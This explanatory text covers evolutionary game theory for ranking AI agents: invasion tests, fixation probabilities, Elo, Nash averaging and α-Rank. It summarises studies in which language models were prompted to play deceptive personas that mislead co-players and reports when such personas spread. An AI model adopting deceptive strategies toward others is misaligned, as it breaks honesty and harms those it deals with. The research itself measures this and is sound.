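Tit-for-tat fails among defectors when a lone user never meets another. Suppose instead that its users meet each other in a fraction r of their matches, perhaps because they are neighbours or because one company runs them all. Each then averages 30r + 9(1 − r) = 9 + 21r points. This exceeds the defectors' 10 points when r is above 1/21, so tit-for-tat can spread if more than one in 21 of its users' matches are with each other.

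Tit-for-tat can spread more easily from a small cluster than in a population that mixes at random, where it must first reach 1/17 of the population, even though the payoffs are the same. With random mixing, defectors meet tit-for-tat players as often as tit-for-tat players meet each other, and they earn 14 points from each of those matches instead of the 10 they earn against another defector. Members of a small cluster mostly play each other, so defectors rarely meet them and average close to 10 points.

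Defectors gain nothing from clustering in a population of tit-for-tat players. If a share r of their matches are against each other, they average 10r + 14(1 − r) points, which is never more than 14. Tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors if they play more than a small share of their matches against each other. With Axelrod's payoffs and n rounds per game, that share is 1/(2n + 1), or one match in 201 when there are a hundred rounds.

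Clustering can help a rare policy spread even when agents have no memory. Brembs describes a simulation by Nowak and May in which agents on a grid play a one-round prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and each square then goes to the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. A lone cooperator disappears, but a block of four can establish itself because each member has more cooperating neighbours than any defector has.

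### The threshold share

When neither of two policies can invade the other, the outcome depends on their starting shares. Let x be the share of policy A, and let everyone else use policy B. Their average payoffs are equal when:

x·u(A, A) + (1 − x)·u(A, B) = x·u(B, A) + (1 − x)·u(B, B)

Solving for x gives the threshold that A must exceed:

x* = [u(B, B) − u(A, B)] / ([u(B, B) − u(A, B)] + [u(A, A) − u(B, A)])

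The numerator is what a lone A loses by entering a population of B, and the other bracketed term is what a lone B loses by entering a population of A. For tit-for-tat and constant defection, these losses are 1 and 16, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 16) = 1/17.

If each policy can invade the other, the same formula gives a stable mixture instead of a threshold. In Chicken, for example, standing firm and yielding each spread when rare, and neither takes over. So positive invasion fitness predicts that a new policy will gain some users, but not how many.

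### Language-model personas

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* provides the payoffs needed to apply the test to language models. The researchers gave copies of one model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, three different personas. Neutral agents simply tried to maximise their own payoff. The prompt told deceptive agents that they could mislead their co-player, and told benevolent ones to value the co-player's payoff as much as their own but to defend themselves against exploitation. Each pairing played 15 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds. Agents could send a message each round, and each move had a 10 percent chance of coming out as the opposite of what the agent intended. The average payoffs per round were:

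| Payoff to | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Each column compares the residents' average earnings with those of possible newcomers. Deceptive residents earn 1.45 among themselves, so a neutral newcomer (1.55) or a benevolent one (1.68) can invade. Benevolent residents earn 1.90 and resist both other personas. Neutral residents earn 2.33 and easily resist a deceptive newcomer (1.69), but a benevolent one earns slightly more than they do (2.34). On these averages, the benevolent persona can invade both others, and neither can invade it.

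The benevolent newcomer's advantage among neutral residents is only 0.01 points per round, or 0.3 points per game, and one different move could change a game's score by more than that. If its true average were 2.32 instead of 2.34, it would fail as a lone newcomer. By the threshold formula, it would then need to make up more than 0.01/(0.01 + 0.06), or about 14 percent, of the population before it spread.

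When the games were resampled 2,000 times to measure uncertainty, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 percent of the resamples, so even its resistance to newcomers is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the deceptive persona fails to spread when rare, since it scores at least 0.27 points below the residents in every population it enters. But this depends on the agents being able to exchange messages. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 percent of resamples and an all-deceptive one in 26 percent.

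The persona's name is also misleading about why it did well. Benevolent agents earned 2.34 points per round against neutral agents, who earned 1.84. In this game, one player can outscore the other only by defecting while the other cooperates, which creates a gap of 5 points. An average gap of 0.5 points therefore means that benevolent agents did this about ten more times per hundred rounds than neutral agents did. Across all their games with messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds.

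The same researchers placed single newcomers in groups of four that shared a resource. Each agent could harvest for itself or clean up to benefit the whole group. When agents could send messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while the benevolent agents earned 1.38. A benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79, while the deceptive agents earned 3.32.

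These comparisons differ from invasion fitness, because in a large population most residents would belong to groups without a newcomer. The correct comparison is between the newcomer's score and the average score in a group of four residents. The deceptive newcomer would almost certainly still outscore the residents, because four benevolent agents would need a total of 28.5 points for their average to match its score, and no group with a single newcomer produced more than 11.5. The benevolent newcomer's failure is less certain, since four deceptive agents might ruin the resource and earn less than 0.79 each.

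### Programs that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, ran a similar analysis with the model Kimi K2, which wrote programs to play on its behalf. Each program could read its opponent's code during the game, and after each match the model could study the opposing program and rewrite its own. They compared three objectives: maximising payoff, maximising it cooperatively, and maximising it with deception where that helped.

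In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. A few agents of another type could not displace either, so which one prevails depends on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, agents move around a grid and gain a point for each coin they collect, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Plain payoff-maximisers took over in this game from every mixed starting population. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative programs did well in the prisoner's dilemma because policies like tit-for-tat are effective and easy to write, whereas the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space and time.

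Deception was thus stable in this prisoner's dilemma but not in the one with messages, although the prompts for the deceptive agents were similar. The studies differed in the model, the amount of random error and what agents could learn about each other, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Neither result supports a general claim about whether deceptive agents can spread.

### Where the test can fail

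The basic test assumes that agents meet at random and cannot choose their partners. Brembs describes models in which a defector leaves as soon as its partner stops cooperating. If it can find a new cooperator immediately, it earns 5 points in every round, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other. Over ten rounds, the defector would earn 50 points to their 30, compared with only 14 if it had to stay with one tit-for-tat partner. This advantage shrinks as the search for a new partner takes longer.

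The result also applies only to the challengers tested. In the three-bidder auctions studied by Wellman and colleagues, residents who offer 30 percent of an item's value resist newcomers who offer 40, 50 or 70 percent, though the 40 percent newcomer earns almost as much as they do (about 50.5 to their 51.5). These tests don't show whether the residents would resist a newcomer who offers 20 percent, or one who changes its offer after each sale.

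Adding policies to the set of possible variants can change whether the population settles. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) studied games with a known number of rounds. With a simple set of conditional cooperators, the population settled at the Nash equilibrium when new variants were very rare. When the set also included policies that react differently to the first round, the population often never settled.

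Finally, the test assumes that residents treat the newcomer as they treat each other and do not change their policies because of it. *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (2013) models agents that decide whether to help another agent based on its reputation, and assumes that newcomers and residents start with the same opinions of everybody. That is reasonable if an existing member of the population has just switched policy, but an agent from an unknown company has no record for others to judge.

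Biologists often assume that a population settles before the next newcomer arrives. Bovier and Kraut quote Hans Metz, a leading figure in the field, as saying that this is rarely true but often gives fair approximations. The approximation is harder to defend when residents can learn, because they may change their policies while the newcomer is still rare. Some newcomers, such as the extortion strategies that can guarantee their user twice the co-player's payoff, may benefit from those changes.

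## How do population size and chance change the result?

The invasion test predicts that a lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors will die out, because it earns less than they do. In a group of 12 agents, however, that player has about a 16 percent chance of eventually taking over. This is about twice the 8.3 percent (1 in 12) chance it would have if agents copied each other at random, regardless of payoff.

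The invasion test assumes a population so large that luck averages out, so it misses takeovers that can happen in a small group. There, a newcomer that earns less at first can spread by luck, and a policy like tit-for-tat earns more than its rivals once it has a few users. The fixation probability is the chance of such a takeover, and it accounts for both the early luck and the later advantage.

### The Moran process

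The usual way to calculate a fixation probability is with the Moran process, a model from population genetics that keeps the number of agents, N, constant. In its simplest form for games, each step works as follows:

1. Every agent plays every other agent, and its total payoff becomes its *fitness*.
2. The process picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to fitness.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random.

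The steps repeat until everyone uses the same policy. Each step can represent learning, in which an agent picks a successful "teacher" and imitates it (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010, *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*).

Suppose that i agents use the newcomer's policy and have fitness f(i), while the other N − i agents have fitness g(i). Each step can raise or lower i by one or leave it unchanged. The chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise is r(i) = g(i)/f(i). Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show how these ratios give the fixation probability, ρ:

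ρ = 1 / [1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)···r(N − 1)]

The formula follows from how much each additional user increases the chance of a takeover. The increase from i to i + 1 users is r(i) times the previous increase. The first increase is ρ, and all N increases must add up to 1, because the chance of a takeover is 0 with no users and 1 with N users. Therefore, ρ is 1 divided by the sum in the brackets.

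If the two policies always earn the same, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N. This is the *neutral benchmark*. Under it, a policy that starts with i users has a chance of i/N, its starting share, of taking over the population.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with 12 agents, a lone tit-for-tat player earns 99 points and each defector earns 114, so r(1) is 1.15. With two tit-for-tat players, the totals are 120 and 118, so r(2) is 0.98. The ratio keeps falling as tit-for-tat spreads, so the policy only needs to grow from one player to two by chance before selection favours it. The bracket is 6.39, which gives a fixation probability of 15.7 percent. A lone defector among 11 tit-for-tat players has a fixation probability of only 0.3 percent.

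### Imitation by pairwise comparison

In another common model, an agent compares its payoff with that of one other agent, picked at random, and may copy it. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use this rule:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other agent's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β sets the *strength of selection*, or how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50 percent whatever the payoffs. If the other agent earns one point more, the chance of copying it is 52 percent at β = 0.1, 73 percent at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 5. The formula for ρ stays the same, except that r(i) is now e^(−β × (newcomers' payoff − residents' payoff)).

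The scale an evaluator uses for payoffs affects the two models differently. In the Moran process above, doubling every payoff changes nothing, but adding the same amount to every payoff makes the differences matter less. In pairwise comparison, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, and adding a constant changes nothing.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show how large the second effect can be in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They simulated 100 imitating agents that chose among four simple rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. All four rules remained common at the smallest payoffs, but almost every agent defected constantly at the largest. Language models that played the same games without imitating anybody instead resembled constant defectors less often, on average, as the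 payoffs grew. An evaluator who reports a fixation probability therefore needs to say how strongly payoffs affect copying and why that strength is realistic.

### The one-third law

One way to avoid choosing an exact strength is to assume that selection is weak. Nowak and colleagues set an agent's fitness to 1 − w + w × (average payoff), where w runs from 0 to 1, and ask what happens when w is close to 0. Let a newcomer earn a against its own kind and b against a resident, and let a resident earn c against a newcomer and d against its own kind. For a small enough w, a lone newcomer has a better than neutral chance if:

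a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

In a large population, the terms with N dominate and the condition becomes a + 2b > c + 2d, so the newcomer's policy must earn more than the residents' when it makes up one third of the population. If each policy resists the other when the other is rare, the condition holds exactly when the threshold share from the previous section, x*, is below 1/3, which is called the *one-third law*.

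The fraction comes from the formula for ρ. The ratio r(i) appears in N − i of its terms, so r(1) appears in nearly all of them and r(N − 1) in one. Payoffs therefore count for more at the early stages, when few agents use the newcomer's policy. When selection is weak, the formula reduces to a sum of the newcomers' payoff advantage at each stage, weighted by N − i. In a large population, the new policy's average share under these weights is one third. Since the payoff advantage is linear in that share, the sum is positive exactly when the advantage at one third is positive.

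Small populations are harder for a policy that does well with its own kind. Agents don't play themselves, so when there are i newcomers, each newcomer meets only i − 1 other newcomers, while each resident meets i. Nowak and colleagues calculate that weak selection favours a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors only if Axelrod's game lasts, on average, more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four and 3 in a very large one.

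They also propose a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations, under which a resident policy must pass two tests. A lone newcomer must have lower fitness than the residents, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N. Constant defection in the ten-round game passes the first test but fails the second when there are 12 agents. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (2021) shows that such cases exist at every finite population size, and that the copying rule generally affects which policies are stable.

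### Strategies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) provides payoffs for applying these tests to language models. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write cooperative and aggressive strategies for a situation described as a story, such as a trade negotiation, and then to adapt them to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The average payoffs per round were:

| Payoff to | Against cooperative | Against aggressive |
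|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2.574 | 0.985 |
| Aggressive | 1.796 | 1.290 |

Each type, when common, resists invasion by the other, since 2.574 is more than 1.796 and 1.290 is more than 0.985. Selection favors cooperative agents once they exceed 0.305/(0.305 + 0.778), or about 28 percent of the population. Because this threshold is below one third, a lone cooperative agent under weak selection has a better chance of taking over a large population than a neutral one would.

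In a population of 12 it does not. The two sides of the condition are then:

Left: 2.574 × 10 + 0.985 × 23 = 48.40

Right: 1.796 × 13 + 1.290 × 20 = 49.15

The left side first exceeds the right at N = 17, by 71.12 to 71.03. The difference is so small that a lone cooperative agent's chance barely changes. If w is 0.01, the agent's chance exceeds the neutral chance by far less than a tenth of one percent of the neutral value.

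The condition also assumes that selection is weak, whereas the simulations behind these payoffs use total payoff as fitness. The full formula then gives a lone cooperative agent a 6.1 percent chance of taking over a population of 12, compared with a neutral chance of 8.3 percent. The chance is 4.1 percent at N = 17 (neutral 5.9 percent) and about 0.1 percent at N = 100 (neutral 1 percent). With selection this strong, a larger population makes it harder to reach the threshold by luck. Nowak and colleagues note that for any fixed strength of selection, the chance of replacing a policy that is the sole best response to itself falls to zero as the population grows. The one-third law is therefore a poor guide when payoffs strongly affect which agents people copy.

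Adding 10 points to every payoff would raise the lone cooperative agent's chance of taking over the group of 12 from 6.1 to 8.2 percent, almost the neutral value, although the game would be the same. Very strong imitation has the opposite effect, making small payoff differences decisive. Four cooperative agents among 12 earn slightly less than the aggressive ones, and five earn slightly more. If agents always copied whoever earned more, a group with four cooperative agents would become entirely aggressive and a group with five would become entirely cooperative. In the Moran process, these groups become entirely cooperative 36 and 47 percent of the time, respectively.

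### Simulated populations of language-model strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, designed the experiment that Zúñiga Bolívar later repeated with newer models. They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The prompt either described the game directly, told a story instead, or asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. A model then turned the strategies into code.

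The researchers put 12 agents into a Moran process. Each agent had an attitude and, for every match of 1,000 rounds, drew at random one of the 25 strategies with that attitude, so the process spread attitudes rather than particular strategies. The population started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other attitudes. In some versions, every move had a 10 percent chance of being switched to its opposite. Willis and colleagues ran each combination 100 times, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran each 500 times.

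The table shows the percentage of runs in Zúñiga Bolívar's study that ended with only aggressive agents. If attitude made no difference, the results would match the starting shares of 33 and 67 percent.

| Model and prompt | 33% start | 33% start, with errors | 67% start | 67% start, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
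| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, story | 24 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Average of all 12 combinations | 12.9 | 28.8 | 41.8 | 64.5 |

Aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in 65 percent of runs, which is consistent with chance. Aggressive agents made up 67 percent of the population at the start, and the standard error over 500 runs is about 2 percentage points. Aggressive strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse than chance, taking over only 12 percent of the time from the same start.

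Policies can perform unequally even when the outcome matches their starting share. With eight aggressive agents, the aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash earn slightly more than the cooperative ones, but they fall behind if the group gains one more cooperative agent. These effects roughly cancel out from this start. From the balanced start, aggressive agents took over in 24 percent of runs, clearly less than their 33 percent starting share.

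The payoff table above predicts both results well, even though it leaves out the neutral attitude. If all the non-aggressive agents had been cooperative, the formula predicts that aggressive agents would take over in 64 percent of runs from the first starting point and 22 percent from the second.

Errors raised the share of aggressive outcomes in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, from both starts. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors can hide aggression, because an agent that can't tell whether a defection was deliberate has less reason to retaliate. But the averages with errors are close to the starting shares, so errors seem to have mostly removed aggression's disadvantage rather than given it an advantage. Even with errors, aggressive strategies in the earlier study earned no more than the others against any type of opponent, though the gaps were usually smaller. Gemini 2.5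 Flash is an exception. With the story prompt and errors, its aggressive strategies finished well above their starting share from both starts.

Without errors, the cooperative attitude came first or tied for first in 10 of the 12 combinations from the balanced start, and the neutral attitude came first in the other two. But Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Running the process 500 times reduces the effect of luck in the copying, but doesn't show how much the results would change if the model wrote a new set. Each provider's own model also turned its strategies into code, so differences between providers may partly reflect coding ability. He also notes an apparent conflict with a study of hundreds of agents, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. It is unclear whether population size or the copying rule explains the difference.

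### Match length

The length of a match can also determine which models survive. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put 24 agents into a repeated prisoner's dilemma: two copies each of ten standard programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Here the language models chose each move themselves, knowing the chance that the match would end after each round. That chance was 10, 25 or 75 percent, so matches averaged about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds.

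Over five phases, policies with higher scores gained agents and those with lower scores lost them. The final numbers, from a start of two agents each, were:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | A program that infers its opponent's strategy (7) |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | None; every policy kept two agents |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (16) |

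In the shortest matches, Gemini cooperated in only 2 percent of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 96 percent. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat cannot resist defection unless matches last more than two rounds on average, so Gemini's frequent defection suited these conditions. Yet the two models had almost the same average scores over the tournament, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, so its average covers only the phases when there were still plenty of cooperators to meet. Gemini's average also includes later phases, when it mostly met other defectors. The tournament averages therefore don't show the difference that decided which model survived.

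Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the 25 percent condition as a stable balance between strategies, but their method may also explain why nothing changed. They squared each policy's score relative to the average, multiplied the result by the policy's number of agents and rounded to a whole number. A policy with two agents had to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third, so a smaller advantage had no effect. This rule also leaves out the chance involved in a Moran process. The researchers ran each condition only once, so it is unclear how often the same models would survive.

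### Rare newcomers and long-run shares

A fixation probability compares only two policies. To compare more, researchers often assume, as in the previous section, that a population settles before the next newcomer arrives. If it settles on a single policy each time, its history is a series of jumps from one policy to another. This is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

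If there are m policies and every newcomer is equally likely to use any of the others, the chance that the next newcomer moves the population from policy A to policy B is:

(fixation probability of B among A) / (m − 1)

The chain's long-run weight for each policy is the share of time the population spends with that policy. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* uses this method to calculate how common different strategies for repeated games become. α-Rank, a method for ranking policies from a table of match results, uses a similar chain.

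With only two policies, the weights are proportional to the policies' fixation probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's strategies in a population of 12, a lone cooperative agent has a 6.1 percent chance of fixation and a lone aggressive agent has a 3.4 percent chance, so the population is cooperative about 64 percent of the time. Both chances are lower than a neutral newcomer's.

Adding a third policy can change the weights considerably. With 12 agents playing the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the population uses tit-for-tat 98 percent of the time if constant defection is the only alternative. If constant cooperation is also possible, the fixation probabilities are:

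| Newcomer | Among tit-for-tat | Among constant defectors | Among constant cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | – | 15.7% | 8.3% |
| Constant defector | 0.3% | – | 47.4% |
| Constant cooperator | 8.3% | 0% | – |

The long-run weights are now 62 percent for tit-for-tat, 29 percent for constant defection and 9 percent for constant cooperation. Defectors rarely replace tit-for-tat directly, but constant cooperators can replace it by neutral drift, after which defectors have almost an even chance of taking over. An evaluator who left constant cooperation out of the set would greatly overestimate how long tit-for-tat lasts.

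The weights also depend on which newcomers arrive most often. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried alternatives to the assumption that every policy is equally likely to appear. They tested these in two standard models, including one of reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found less cooperation in both. New AI products are also unlikely to be a random draw from all possible policies, since developers often build on existing systems.

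### Products released to many users at once

The rare-newcomer method fits a market where one firm tries a new bidding agent and others copy it slowly. It fits poorly when a company releases a product to millions of users on the same day or updates a model that many agents already use. The new policy then starts with a substantial share of the population, so it may skip the stage when it is rare and would have performed poorly.

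Traulsen and Hauert give a version of the formula for any starting number, which applies to this case. To find the chance of a takeover from i users, one adds up the first i terms in the bracket and divides by the sum of all N terms. For cooperative agents by Gemini 2.5 Flash in a population of 12, the results are:

| Cooperative agents at the start | Chance of taking over | Neutral chance |
|---|---|---|
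| 1 | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 35.7% | 33.3% |

One cooperative agent does worse than chance, while a group of four does better. In a very large population, luck matters much less, and the result depends mostly on whether a release passes the 28 percent threshold. It would probably fail if it reached 20 percent of agents and probably take over if it reached 40 percent.

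Several products may also arrive before the population has settled. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal show that when new policies appear very often, all policies remain about equally common, and selection favours those with above-average payoffs against this even mix. In the ten-round game, constant defection averages 24.7 points against an equal mix of the three policies, tit-for-tat 23 and constant cooperation 20. So with the same payoffs, the most common policy changes from tit-for-tat to constant defection when new policies go from rare to frequent.

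Even infrequent newcomers can arrive too often for the method to work if two policies can each invade the other, as in Chicken. One of them must eventually take over a finite population, but Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size. In a large market, both policies could remain in use for far longer than any evaluation period, so the mix of policies would matter more than which one eventually took over.

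## How can a table of match results be turned into a ranking?

Invasion tests and fixation probabilities both start from a payoff table. An evaluator can work out this table by hand for simple rules such as tit-for-tat, but has to run trading programs or language models against each other and record their payoffs. The resulting table is called an *empirical game*.

A table of match results gives each policy a row of payoffs. There are several ways to reduce a row to a single score, and they can produce opposite rankings. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, some methods rank tit-for-tat above the constant defector, some rank it below, and one ranks them equally.

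### Building the table

The usual procedure is *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which has these steps:

1. Choose a few policies.
2. Simulate combinations of them many times.
3. Enter each policy's average payoff in each combination into a table.
4. Solve the table, usually by finding a Nash equilibrium.
5. Search outside the table for a policy that would earn more against the equilibrium.
6. Add that policy and return to step 2. Stop when the search finds nothing better.

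Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give a small game that shows the loop at work. Whatever one player wins, the other loses:

| Payoff to | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the evaluator starts with only A. The best response to A is C, which wins 3, so the evaluator adds C to the table. With A and C available, both players use C in equilibrium. The best response to C is B, which wins 2, so the evaluator adds B. Both players now use B in equilibrium, and the search ends because nothing beats B.

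The opponent used in step 5 affects what the search finds. If the evaluator had searched for the best response to an even mix of A and C, they would have found C again and added nothing in that round, because C earns 1.5 against that mix while B earns 1.05.

The number of simulations can also grow quickly. The three-bidder auction from the first section has 27 combinations of three policies, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. With 20 players and eight policies, there are more than a quintillion combinations, or 888,030 if the players are interchangeable. Researchers sometimes shrink the game further by letting one player in a small table represent a block of agents in the full game. Wellman and colleagues describe a study that used tables with four or six players to analyse financial markets with up to 216 agents.

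### Payoff loss against equilibrium opponents

*Regret* in a payoff table is the most that a player could gain by switching to another policy while everyone else stays put:

regret = payoff of the best available policy − payoff of the policy in use

Policy regret, the subject of a later section, also counts how the others would have reacted to the switch.

Suppose two of the three bidders in the auction offer 70 percent of an item's value and the third offers 30 percent. Each high bidder earns 25.6 but could earn 39.8 by switching to 30 percent, so each has a regret of 14.2. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone's regret is zero.

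To rank policies this way, the evaluator puts each one among opponents who play an equilibrium and measures how much less it earns than the best response. In the auction's only equilibrium, everyone offers 30 percent:

| Share of value offered | Average payoff against all opponents | Loss against equilibrium opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 37.2 | 7.3 |
| 70% | 25.5 | 22.6 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the average makes 50 percent look almost as good as 30 percent, because it counts many matches against bidders who offer 70 percent and would earn more by offering less.

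Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman defined this loss measure in a 2007 analysis of the supply-chain game from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games for which research groups wrote trading programs. The groups worked independently and took different approaches, so understanding how their programs had affected each other often required careful analysis afterward. Wellman and colleagues report that an empirical game helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament had bouts of ruinous price cutting. Unlike a tournament score, which depends on everyone who happened to enter, the loss measure counts only opponents who have no reason to change their policy.

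The measure gives a single ranking only if all the table's equilibria lead to the same one. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a constant defector scores 16 points less than the best response in a population of tit-for-tat players, while tit-for-tat scores 1 point less than the best response in a population of constant defectors. Both populations are in equilibrium, so the evaluator's choice between them determines which policy ranks first.

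### Why averages and Elo ratings fail

A plain average avoids this choice, but it depends on how many times each policy appears in the table. Suppose that a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point and a loss −1. If each policy enters once, all three average zero. If scissors enters twice, the averages change:

| Payoff to | Rock | Paper | Scissors 1 | Scissors 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
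| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Scissors 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rock now ranks first, although it plays exactly as before. A developer could exploit this by submitting several copies of a policy that their main entry beats.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, have the same weakness. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts who will win:

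chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Elo changes a player's rating after each match in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo is still widely used, including on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two language models' answers to the same prompt.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, Elo gives all three policies the same rating, so it predicts an even match between paper and rock, although paper always wins. Entering scissors twice makes the prediction worse. The ratings that fit the results then place rock about 92 points above scissors and paper about 92 points below it, which implies that rock has a 74 percent chance of beating paper.

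Such cycles also occur among sophisticated programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and another program called Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second in 70 percent of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60 percent. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding two extra numbers per program to describe cyclic strengths and weaknesses gave the right favourite in all three. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as other games with cycles.

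### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a ranking method that duplicates cannot distort. It treats the table as a game in which two people each choose a policy, or a random mix of policies, and are scored by how their choice does against the other's. An equilibrium mix is one that no choice can beat on average. A policy's *Nash average* is its average result against this mix. If there are several equilibrium mixes, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the policies.

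If the table includes two copies of scissors, the equilibrium mix is one third rock, one third paper and one sixth for each copy of scissors. Against this mix, rock loses to paper a third of the time and beats scissors a third of the time, so it scores zero. Paper and both copies of scissors also score zero, so the extra copy doesn't change the scores. Weak policies can't distort the scores either, because the equilibrium mix leaves them out.

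Wellman and colleagues point out that Nash averaging amounts to ranking by loss against equilibrium opponents, with a rule for choosing the equilibrium. The rule works well in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because all equilibria of such a game have the same value. In other games, the equilibria can differ greatly. In the most even equilibrium of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat makes up 1/17 of the population, the share at which the two policies tie. But that mix is unstable, so there is little reason to expect opponents to play it.

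A small change in the results can also cause a large change in the scores. Balduzzi and colleagues take three policies that beat each other in a cycle and gradually strengthen the first. All three score 0 until the first policy no longer loses to either of the others. Just beyond that point, the second policy's score drops to about −1.5.

Nash averaging can also rank agents by their results on a set of tasks. The equilibrium then favours tasks that the agents find hard. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best AI agents of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a ranking may depend on only a few tasks, and that evaluators cannot give more weight to tasks they consider important. It proposes treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Voting methods can also be unaffected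 by duplicates, but they ignore the size of each win.

Removing the effect of duplicates is not always desirable. The second copy of scissors adds no information if two developers submitted the same program. But if scissors appears twice because half of all customers use it, the count reflects the population mix, and a company that sells rock should expect to do well.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a model of how populations change. Each player's role, such as buyer or seller, has its own population, in which everyone starts with the same policy. The method has four steps:

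1. List every combination of policies, with one policy per role.
2. Link any two combinations that differ in a single role's policy.
3. For each link, calculate the fixation probability of one newcomer in that role.
4. Calculate the share of time that the populations spend at each combination in the long run. These shares are the scores.

The fixation probability in step 3 is:

ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

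Here d is the newcomer's payoff minus the residents', m is the population size and α is the strength of selection. If d is zero, ρ is 1/m. The formula is simpler than the one in the previous section because members of the same population never play each other, so the payoff gap stays constant while the newcomer's policy spreads. To get the chance of each move, the method divides ρ by the number of possible one-policy changes.

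When both players in a game have the same role, one population is enough, and each point on the graph is a single policy. Here, d is the newcomer's payoff in a match against a resident minus the resident's payoff in that match.

Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate this version with a biased game of rock-paper-scissors. Its equilibrium mix is 1/16 rock, 5/8 paper and 5/16 scissors, which is what results if rock gains 1 point from scissors, paper gains 0.5 from rock and scissors gains 0.1 from paper. With these payoffs and 50 agents, the long-run shares are:

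| Strength of selection (α) | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 68% | 11% |
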